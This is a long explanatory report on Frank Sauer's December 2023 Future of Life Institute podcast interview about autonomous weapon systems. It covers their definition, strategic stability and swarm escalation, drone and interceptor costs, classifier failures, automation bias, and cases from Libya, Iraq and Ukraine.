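# Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems: the Future of Life Institute Podcast Interview of December 2023

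## The interview, its guest and the basic terms

*Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* is a podcast interview about autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, published it on 14 December 2023. The guest, Frank Sauer, is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces. The host, Gus Docker, directs the podcast and has a background in philosophy and computer science. Navies and armies have used a few autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and shells. Since 2014, governments have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva whether the spread of autonomy to other weapons calls for new international law.

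The Future of Life Institute recording runs for 1 hour, 42 minutes and 40 seconds, in eleven chapters:

| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | Autonomy in weapon systems | 12:19 |
| 0:12:19 | Balance of offense and defense | 7:46 |
| 0:20:05 | Killer drone systems | 8:48 |
| 0:28:53 | Is autonomy like nuclear weapons? | 8:27 |
| 0:37:20 | Low-tech defenses against drones | 11:09 |
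| 0:48:29 | Autonomy and power balance | 11:55 |
| 1:00:24 | Tricking autonomous systems | 7:29 |
| 1:07:53 | Unpredictability of autonomous systems | 5:23 |
| 1:13:16 | Will we trust autonomous systems too much? | 14:12 |
| 1:27:28 | Legal terminology | 4:44 |
| 1:32:12 | Political possibilities | 10:28 |

After opening with the concept, Docker and Sauer discuss military matters for about 48 minutes, covering attack and defence, drones, the comparison with nuclear weapons and the balance of power. They spend another 27 minutes on how autonomous systems fail and on people's trust in them, the subject of the longest chapter. The last quarter of an hour covers law and diplomacy.

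FLI published a short description and the chapter titles with the recording, but no transcript. This report therefore attributes only the choice of topics to the interview. Sauer's views come from his own articles and other interviews, each of which is named.

### Sauer and the Future of Life Institute

Much of Sauer's research concerns nuclear weapons. His book *Atomic Anxiety* is about deterrence, taboo and the non-use of US nuclear weapons since 1945. He is also head of research at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, which belongs to the Munich university. The institute's profile of him, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*, recommends the FLI interview as a "deep dive" into the emergence, benefits, risks and possible regulation of autonomy in weapons.

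Sauer has been both a scholar and an advocate on autonomous weapons. He joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics, in 2010, a year after its founding, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a course chapter that draws on his work. The network later helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a worldwide coalition of non-governmental organisations. A short biography by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Frank Sauer*, adds that he is a senior advisor to the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons. It also lists him as an expert on the commission for the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a European project to build a new fighter aircraft and accompanying drones, so he advises people who build weapons as well as people who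 want to restrict them.

In 2022 Sauer and the political scientist Elvira Rosert won the Bernard Brodie Prize for their research on regulating weapon autonomy. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the successful earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They shared the campaign's aim of a binding treaty but judged its strategy "suboptimal". They argued that the campaigners had copied the methods that worked against mines and lasers, although autonomy is a different kind of thing from either.

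FLI is an advocate too. It funded *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about small drones that hunt people, according to Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worked on the film and was interviewed by Crowder (2017). In its press release for the sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), FLI reported more than 70 million views for the first film and called for a treaty. Its campaign page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, behave very unpredictably or escape meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Sauer favours much the same structure. Host and guest therefore both came from the side that wants regulation, and there was no third participant to argue against it.

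They do differ in tone. The 2021 press release announced that slaughterbots had already appeared on the battlefield. Two months earlier, in a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Sauer (2021) had been more careful about the best-known report of such an attack, in which United Nations investigators described autonomous drones attacking fighters in Libya in 2020. Sauer pointed out that it remained unclear whether a person had been piloting the drones and whether the drones had hit anyone.

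### Autonomy as a function

Sauer describes autonomy as a function that almost any weapon could perform. In *Stepping back from the brink*, an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Sauer (2021) starts from the steps of an attack, which soldiers call the targeting cycle or kill chain. The steps are finding a possible target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack, engaging it with force and assessing the effect. A person or a machine can do each step, and many weapons combine the two.

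The ICRC calls selection and engagement the "critical functions" because whoever hands them over to a machine hands over the decision to use force. A weapon counts as autonomous when it completes the cycle, including these two steps, without human intervention. Existing weapons differ widely, as the examples in Sauer's article show.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Loitering munition (Harpy) | Ship's missile defence (Phalanx) |
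|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Partly machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fix | Crew, with sensor aids | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Crew, with sensor aids | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Crew | Machine | Machine |
| Engage | Crew | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Crew | People or other sensors | Machine |

The remotely piloted drone can fly between satellite-navigation waypoints by itself, which automates part of finding a target, but its crew still picks the target and fires. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Sauer considers it probably the best example of an autonomous weapon already in service. It searches only for radar signals and attacks without supervision when it detects one. People decide whether to launch it and where to send it, but not which radar it hits.

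Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as American warships' last line of defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions it performs autonomously. The navy first put one on a ship in 1980. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, names several systems that work similarly, including the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, the German MANTIS defence against rockets and shells, and the Harpy.

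Early in the Geneva talks, some governments tried to keep guns like Phalanx out of the debate by calling them "automatic". On this view, an automatic system stands in one place and repeats a few programmed actions in a controlled setting, while an autonomous one has more time and more room to manoeuvre. Sauer rejects the distinction because engineers have never agreed on where it lies. He cites the industry standard for self-driving cars, which defines six levels of "driving automation" and calls the highest "full vehicle autonomy".

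Sauer distinguishes between autonomous weapons by their targets. In his view, a machine that shoots down missiles and mortar shells saves lives and raises no humanitarian concern, and the debate started over giving machines the same freedom to fire at people. According to the U.S. Navy, the Phalanx gun also engages high-speed aircraft automatically, and an aircraft may have a pilot in it. The same gun in the same mode can therefore fall on either side of Sauer's distinction, depending on what is flying towards the ship.

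The autonomy Sauer accepts also depends on the setting. He accepts that a frigate's defences may fire by themselves at anti-ship missiles for short periods on the open sea, where there is little else to hit. But he wants a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell from an AI-assisted gun on a tank in a city.

Autonomous weapons don't require artificial intelligence. Terminal defences, the guns and missiles that stop an incoming munition in its last seconds of flight, selected their own targets long before modern machine learning. AI has changed the scale, because computer vision now lets engineers give the critical functions to weapons that used to need a person to see the target. Sauer therefore treats autonomous weapons as a present problem. A definition that required human-like intelligence would make them a future one and exclude the Harpy.

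### Why Sauer avoids "killer robots"

Sauer once used the campaigners' vocabulary himself, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), where he argued in the subtitle that the time had come "to Ban Autonomous Weapons Systems". In his 2021 ICRC post, he uses "killer robots" only in the name of the campaign and writes instead of autonomy *in* weapons systems.

A ban on killer robots would require inspectors to identify them, and Sauer gives several reasons in the ICRC post why they could not. Engineers can add autonomous targeting to almost any weapon, present or future, and nobody can see from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input. The function may also be spread across a network, with the sensor, the software and the gun in different places. He writes that autonomy may in the end come down to ticking a box in a user interface.

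Older arms control relied on counting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped items of military hardware that both sides had defined. If the same drone can be autonomous one day and remotely controlled the next, a count of drones does not show whether they are used autonomously. Sauer instead wants states to agree on a norm that specifies which steps of the targeting cycle a person must perform, and in what circumstances.

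Rosert and Sauer call the phrase "killer robots" a "double-edged sword". It attracts the press, which likes to illustrate the subject with the Terminator, but its "sci-fi-feel" lets opponents of a treaty dismiss the talks as speculation about weapons that do not exist. In the International Reports' *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an earlier interview translated from German, Sauer said he worried about the hasty use of technology that is available now and is "dumb" compared with people, and not much about robot uprisings. His example was a gun turret that the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had fitted with image recognition. It would probably struggle to tell soldiers from civilians, and almost certainly could not recognise that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

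Sauer also objects to two words in the official diplomatic term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Lethality is not decisive, he argues, since states have banned lasers that blind without killing. "Autonomy" suggests a machine that reasons and can bear responsibility; according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium chapter, "automation" would do just as well. Sauer keeps the word "autonomy" because everyone else uses it, but defines it narrowly. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, a German essay on national rules, he uses AWS to stand for "autonomy in weapon systems", by which he means delegating target selection and engagement to a machine. He adds that such delegation is neither new nor a problem in itself.

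Sauer's wording describes autonomous weapons better by focusing on a function, but Rosert and Sauer admit that this makes it much harder to campaign against them. The campaigns against mines and blinding lasers could point to a recognisable object and a recognisable injury, such as a lost leg or lost sight. A function has no such image, and an autonomous weapon leaves the same wounds as one under remote control.

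### Weapons that fire and software that advises

Armed forces also use AI earlier in the targeting cycle, in decision-support systems, which suggest targets or actions to people but do not fire. Such a system may search drone footage, intercepted calls and satellite images for patterns and produce a list of possible targets. A person then approves or rejects each one, and a separate weapon, often an ordinary one, carries out the attack. Of the six steps, the software helps to find, fix and track targets and proposes which to select, but it leaves the engagement to people.

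*Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, argues that more than ten years of UN talks on autonomous weapons have overshadowed these other military uses of AI. Sauer's writing has the same emphasis. In a footnote to *Stepping back from the brink*, he sets aside autonomy in the earlier stages of the cycle. Researchers have since begun to study the two technologies together. Blanchard and Bruun's report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), compares how each affects the human role in decisions on force, the risks of unintended harm each carries and the existing policies that apply to each.

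The boundary is less clear in practice than on paper. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper in favor of discussing each military use of AI separately, highlights "last mile targeting", in which AI guides a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator. If a pilot picks out a vehicle and the drone completes the attack by itself after the signal fails, a person has selected the target and a machine has engaged it. This does not meet Sauer's definition, which requires the machine to do both, unless the drone loses the vehicle and selects another.

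Decision-support software also blurs the line between human and machine selection of targets. An officer who approves a computer's list in a few seconds per name formally selects the targets, but the software has done nearly all the work. Whether the officer still exercises judgment depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and inspecting the software cannot settle the question.

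## Strategic reasoning: offence, defence and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Three chapters of the interview deal with strategy: the balance of offence and defence, whether autonomy is like nuclear weapons, and the balance of power. Sauer had already worked on all three with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund who studies new military technologies. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises between armed rivals more dangerous. They were writing about a kind of war that nobody had fought, so they reasoned from the Cold War, remotely piloted drones and stock markets. Reasoning like this can show that a danger is possible and what conditions it needs, but not how likely it is.

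### From faster weapons to an arms race

Strategic stability exists when rival states have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. Altmann and Sauer treat the two incentives separately, following a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. An arms race is unstable when one side's new weapons lead the other to respond, which pushes the first side to build still more. A crisis is unstable when the weapons give either side a reason to attack quickly, before it has reliable information.

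Altmann and Sauer begin with the radio link that carries a remotely piloted drone's pictures to its crew and the crew's orders back. An enemy can jam or hijack the link, and each order takes time to arrive. A weapon that decides on board avoids both problems. Altmann and Sauer consider the time saved by far the biggest gain, because a faster weapon beats one that has to wait for orders. Since they wrote, jamming has become a stronger motive for autonomy than they allowed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the link as the weakness that today's unmanned systems share, and estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine.

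Once one state has such weapons, its rivals have a reason to copy them. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to do so. In the International Reports interview, Sauer calls this a classic security dilemma, in which each state arms because it can't be sure the other won't, and the collective risk grows. He thinks both Washington and Beijing understand the danger. Chinese writers have a term, "battlefield singularity", for the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the fighting.

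The technology is also cheap to copy. Altmann and Sauer noted that lidar units, the laser sensors in self-driving cars, had fallen from five-figure prices to a few hundred dollars. The rest is mostly software, which costs almost nothing to copy and which hackers can steal. They expected any country that was developing armed drones to manage some degree of autonomy. Two countries had armed drones in 2001 and ten had them in 2016, and Sauer put the number at 38 in 2021. The 2016 and 2021 figures are not strictly comparable, because the think tank that keeps the list had begun to include countries with only development programmes.

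Sauer prefers "diffusion" to "proliferation", which suggests a spread from one or two origins, as with nuclear weapons. The Shahed, a long-range attack drone, is a good example of diffusion. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia now mass-produces this Iranian design with Western electronics and Chinese components. But an airframe spreads more easily than software that can tell a soldier from a farmer. Altmann and Sauer expected careful militaries to spend years on that problem while less scrupulous ones fielded something crude, so the states that adopt autonomy fastest may also use it worst.

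### A false alarm between two swarms

The escalation argument concerns two autonomous forces that react to each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe crisis in which both sides expect war and their swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, are operating close to each other. Suppose the swarms of states A and B patrol a narrow strait. Each government has programmed its swarm to shoot at any sign of a launch, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire.

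1. Sunlight glints off one of B's drones, and A's software classifies the flash as a rocket flame.
2. A's swarm fires within a fraction of a second. Nobody in A has seen the flash.
3. B's sensors detect incoming fire. This time the reading is correct, and B's swarm shoots back.
4. A's swarm now has real evidence of an attack and commits the rest of its drones.
5. Officers on both sides see a battle on their screens. They need minutes to work out what happened, and by then most of the drones are gone.

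In an earlier episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell described the same sequence, in which one side responds by mistake and the other correctly reads the response as an attack. Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, added that even a tiny error rate matters in a large swarm. If each of 10,000 drones independently has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a patrol, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63 per cent. Drones that share information can also pass one drone's mistake to all the others.

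Cold War false alarms ended better because officers had time to check them. Sunlight on clouds and a misplaced training tape both produced warnings of nuclear attack, but missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Sauer's main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a satellite reported several American missile launches. Petrov judged the alarm false, partly on a gut feeling and partly because he did not fully trust the system. (Sauer's article places this during NATO's Able Archer exercise, but the exercise took place some weeks later.) A less sceptical officer might have passed the alarm on, even with time to check it.

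Altmann and Sauer cite two cases from commerce as evidence that algorithms can run out of control together. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which automatic circuit breakers stopped. States have no common authority that could halt the interaction between two swarms, and rival armies can't test their software against each other in advance. The analogy adequately shows how algorithms can run out of control together, but not how often they would, since trading programs also interact all day without a crash.

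The closest thing to a direct test in Sauer's 2021 article is a wargame by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Players set their simulated forces to "full auto" to signal resolve, and in one case the machines used force that the people had not intended. One case in one game with invented forces is thin evidence, but it suggests that leaders may give up control on purpose to look determined, a motive the strait example lacks.

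The outcome depends heavily on how the two governments deploy their swarms. Altmann and Sauer mention that a swarm might evade instead of shooting back, and if A had chosen that rule, the glint would have caused only a burst of manoeuvring. Greater distance between the swarms, or permission to fire only at incoming munitions, would also stop the escalation. After step 5, people are again making the decisions, and the losses they face are machines rather than crews. The step from there to war is the least developed part of the argument. It is most plausible near nuclear forces, where a swarm could damage antennas or track missile submarines, and where a government might mistake a skirmish for the start of a disarming strike.

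### What a drone and an interceptor cost

Altmann and Sauer also expected autonomous weapons to tempt states into deliberate attacks. The attacker risks no crews and can afford to lose cheap drones, and a swarm can come from many directions at once. They conceded that none of these points was new alone, but argued that the combination gives an advantage to whoever attacks first.

The fighting with Iran in early 2026 provided prices for part of this claim. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), a report from the Oregon public broadcaster, puts the cost of a Shahed-136 at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. A current Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $4 million, according to the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, an essay by a US Army air-defence officer. The defender therefore pays 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker for a single shot. The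 Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* notes that military protocol calls for at least two missiles per target, and firing two doubles the ratio to between 160 and 400.

Cheaper defences reverse the result. IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* gives the price of the guided rockets that fighter jets fire at drones, and Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the price of Merops, an interceptor drone proven in Ukraine. Siegel's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations* gives the lowest price, for small Ukrainian interceptors.

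| Defence | Cost of the shot | Multiple of a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Two PAC-3 MSE missiles | $8 million | 229 |
| One PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | 114 |
| Guided rocket from a jet | $20,000 to $30,000, plus flying costs | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Merops interceptor drone | Under $20,000 | Under 0.6 |
| Small Ukrainian interceptor | From $2,100 | 0.06 |

Unit prices leave out both the drones that never arrive and the value of whatever the interceptor protects. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits, which is still only a third of the figure for its most cost-effective missile. The Modern War Institute essay compares the $4 million missile with a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew, and on that comparison even firing two missiles is well worth the money.

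Supply may matter more than either. "Capacity is even more important than cheap," the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako said in Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to IBTimes UK, enough for 300 targets at two shots each. Russia launched around 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025. At that rate, a year's production of interceptors would have lasted less than two days.

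These prices don't measure the effect of autonomy. The Shahed-136 flies to a destination its crew programs before launch and doesn't select a target, so it is not an autonomous weapon by Sauer's definition. The example supports his and Altmann's point about large numbers of cheap weapons, but it doesn't show whether autonomy will favour the attacker. Autonomy could well help defenders. Fox News quotes a Ukrainian warning that interceptor drones are useless without trained pilots and specialised software. A drone that found its own target would need fewer pilots. But better defence is not always stabilising. American and Soviet leaders limited missile defences in the Cold War partly because they feared a shield would make a first strike more attractive.

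### Autonomous and nuclear weapons compared

A 2015 open letter from FLI compared the revolutionary potential of autonomous weapons to that of gunpowder and nuclear arms. Altmann and Sauer accept that autonomous weapons might revolutionise warfare, but they find that controlling them has little in common with controlling nuclear weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A large, dedicated state programme | Often an existing drone plus software |
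| Materials | Ores, centrifuges, high-speed fuses | Mostly civilian parts on open sale |
| Counting | Warheads and launchers | No fixed object, since a setting can change the mode |
| Verification | Inspection against agreed counting rules | No proven method |
| Taboo | No use in war since 1945 | No settled norm, and some types in service |

Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons also differ in destructive power. The small drones that Altmann and Sauer discuss carry a few hundred grams at most. Russell argues that such drones could become weapons of mass destruction if used in large numbers. Because nobody has to supervise each attack, a buyer could launch a couple of hundred thousand at a city. The attacker would still have to buy and launch all those drones, whereas a single nuclear warhead can cause mass destruction.

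Scholars usually explain the non-use of nuclear weapons by fear of retaliation (deterrence) and a taboo against their use, the two themes of Sauer's *Atomic Anxiety*. Neither explanation carries over easily to autonomous weapons. A country that attacks with drones doesn't risk its own destruction, and it is hard to build a taboo around a function that navies have relied on for decades.

The Cold War measures that best suit autonomous weapons are those that gave leaders more time to decide. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and limited the weapons that most increased the pressure to launch early, such as missiles with several warheads. States could similarly keep swarms apart or forbid them to attack nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer raised this possibility but thought it unlikely that any capable state would accept the military loss. Nuclear-style controls on materials would work badly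 for autonomous weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) calls worldwide availability inevitable and restrictions on AI hardware and software futile.

Altmann and Sauer propose a "glass box" instead of counting. Every relevant weapon would record its sensor data and the orders it received. The box would store a time stamp and a hash, a short code computed from the record. If anyone altered the record, the hash would no longer match. After a suspicious attack, other states could demand the record and check it against the hash. This might expose a violation afterwards, but it couldn't stop the exchange over the strait, and a government could refuse to hand over the record. In the International Reports interview, Sauer admitted that he did not know whether verification would work, because nobody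 had seriously researched it.

### Who gains, and who is racing

Sauer doubts that any country can monopolise autonomy as the United States once monopolised stealth aircraft. In his 2021 article, he writes that weaker parties could use cheap, scalable weapons to change the balance with stronger ones, and that the great powers should want regulation for that reason. A small state with a large neighbour could decide for the same reason that it does not want regulation. According to Sauer, India already sees a chance to catch up with high-tech militaries.

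Recent wars support both readings. Cheap weapons have helped weaker states: Ukraine has defended itself with inexpensive interceptors, and Iran has imposed heavy costs on the United States. But this advantage lasts only until stronger states mass-produce such weapons. Russia has used an Iranian design to bombard Ukraine on a scale that Iran could hardly match.

Altmann and Sauer limit their escalation argument to rivals who both have autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues extend the worry to unequal wars. A government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers and faces less protest at home, so it may start wars it would otherwise have avoided. They argue that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, even if each war kills fewer civilians.

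The clearest recent sign of competition is the US Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer will lead it, and each armed service will add a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon had already asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the group's previous $226 million. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the request for all drone and counter-drone work at nearly $74 billion. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, says on its page *Autonomous Warfare* that it aims to "overwhelm the adversary with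 unmanned mass".

That is the logic of speed and numbers that Altmann and Sauer described, and the sums of money suggest urgency. It is weaker evidence of an arms race in their sense, which requires each side to respond to the other's deployments. Hegseth's stated reason was the war in Ukraine, which he took to show the need to adapt quickly, and much of the money would buy remotely piloted drones and defences against drones. The command is also still mostly a plan. Myers (2026) reported in late October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, that its target date is 1 October 2027, that it needs legislation from Congress, and that its start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass.

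## Tests and battlefields: how the systems fail and how people use them

Altmann and Sauer had to imagine their swarms, but there is direct evidence on the narrower questions of how well machines recognise targets and how carefully people check the machines' suggestions. Five chapters of the interview cover these questions, as well as drones and simple defences against them. The evidence gets weaker closer to the fighting, because armies and manufacturers control most battlefield figures.

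### Recognition outside the training data

An image classifier learns from labelled examples. During training, it adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels, and it can use any pattern that improves the match, even one unrelated to the object. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stand in open fields, the classifier learns to treat the field as evidence of a tank and may then fail to recognise a tank in a car park. In the International Reports interview, Sauer calls such systems "competent, but not intelligent". They recognise cats in photos, sometimes more reliably than people do, but "fail spectacularly" on inputs they were not optimised for.

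Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured this weakness in *ImageNet-D*. They used an image generator to show everyday objects against odd backgrounds or with odd textures and materials. They kept the pictures that fooled several models and had people check the labels, which left 4,835 images. On this set the accuracy of other vision models fell by up to 60 per cent. Since the researchers chose the pictures for their difficulty, the figure doesn't measure how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use. Pictures chosen to fool some models also fooled others, which is more worrying for weapons because drones from different makers might all make the same mistake.

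An enemy will also look for such pictures on purpose. Small changes that a person would hardly notice in an object can alter a classifier's output, and cruder tricks work too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes a test in which engineers spent days training a system to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded by moving or covering themselves in ways the training had not included. This is one anecdote about one prototype, but it shows why good test results may not last, since the testers had measured how the system performed against people who were not trying to beat it.

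Some of Sauer's worries would remain even with better recognition. Whether a soldier is surrendering depends on the soldier's intent, which a weapon has to infer from the whole scene. The largest AI models now interpret scenes far better than the gun turret he was discussing, but the small processor on a cheap drone can only run a much smaller model.

### A worked example: ten tanks among 5,000 civilian vehicles

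Even a very good classifier can endanger civilians if real targets are rare. Suppose a classifier finds 99 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. In an area with 10 tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, it will flag about 10 tanks (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and 50 civilian vehicles (0.01 × 5,000). A weapon that attacked everything it flagged would destroy about five civilian vehicles for every tank, even though its maker could truthfully claim 99 per cent accuracy.

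The same classifier performs very differently elsewhere:

| Tanks in the area | Civilian vehicles | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.9 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 99 | 50 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 5 | 99.5% |

The first row resembles a town that a few tanks are passing through, and the last resembles an armoured battle in open country. To estimate how many civilians are at risk, a commander therefore needs to know not only the error rate from a test range but also the number of civilian vehicles in the area, which can change within an hour. To reduce the expected false alarms in the first area to one, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one civilian vehicle in 5,000, a fiftieth of the assumed rate.

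A human check helps, but how much depends on the checker. If an officer reviews the 60 flags and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, 10 civilian vehicles remain on the list, as many as there are tanks.

### How far people trust the machine

Automation bias would lower that 80 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after receiving a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

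Because the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, the shape of this curve is more informative than any single value. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). Their participants saw images of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, before deciding in a simulation whether to fire on targets they had briefly seen. A robot then commented on each choice. Its advice was random, yet when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in roughly two-thirds of cases. About 70 per cent of their first answers were right, but only about half of their final ones were.

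Professionals do better than this, though perhaps not well enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. For one randomly assigned group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the other. The trial was small and concerned medicine, and the doctors had more than an hour for six cases, far longer than an air-defence crew gets for one aircraft. But it suggests that a short course isn't enough. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, 20 hours may only bring people to the point where they trust AI too much.

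Air-defence crews have already made such mistakes with live missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. On 2 April another battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's earlier book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself. Its missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar because he believed an enemy radar was tracking him. No one was hurt.

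In the first case a person approved the shot, and in the second nobody meant to fire. The Patriot crew could have vetoed the shot at the Tornado, but they had no independent information to contradict the screen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 review of the Patriot that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also described a version of the tank problem. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target, so even a tiny rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone.

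These accidents also complicate Sauer's exception for defences against incoming projectiles, since the Patriots mistook aircraft with people inside for just such projectiles.

### Killer drones in Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 case, which Sauer treated cautiously in 2021, is still the best-known candidate for an autonomous attack on people. In March 2021 the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya described how forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel wrote that users had programmed the weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own victim. The maker, STM, later said that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the order,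 although it had advertised the weapon's autonomous features. The report is good evidence that somebody brought such a drone to the war, but it offers little evidence of how anyone used it.

Far more material comes from Ukraine, mostly about a modest form of autonomy. The typical weapon is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from its camera. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for these drones, says in Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready* that Ukraine built four million FPV drones in a year. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link. The link can also fail when the drone descends to hit a vehicle, because a hill, a wood or the curve of the Earth then blocks the signal. The pilot may see nothing for the last 20 to 60 metres.

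Terminal guidance deals with that gap. The pilot finds a target and locks on from 200 to 500 metres away, and the software steers the drone into it even if the picture disappears. This is "last mile targeting", which does not meet Sauer's definition of an autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

The main alternative is an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone. It can't be jammed by radio, but it is heavy. By Azhnyuk's figures, a 20-kilometre fibre adds about three kilograms, so the drone has to be larger and can carry only one or two kilograms of explosives. Many hits now happen 30 to 40 kilometres away, which is at or beyond the practical limit for fibre. He adds that fibre has become expensive because AI data centres are buying the same product. He says fibre protects the link while AI replaces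 the human, so the two can be combined. One program might direct hundreds of drones that would otherwise each need a pilot.

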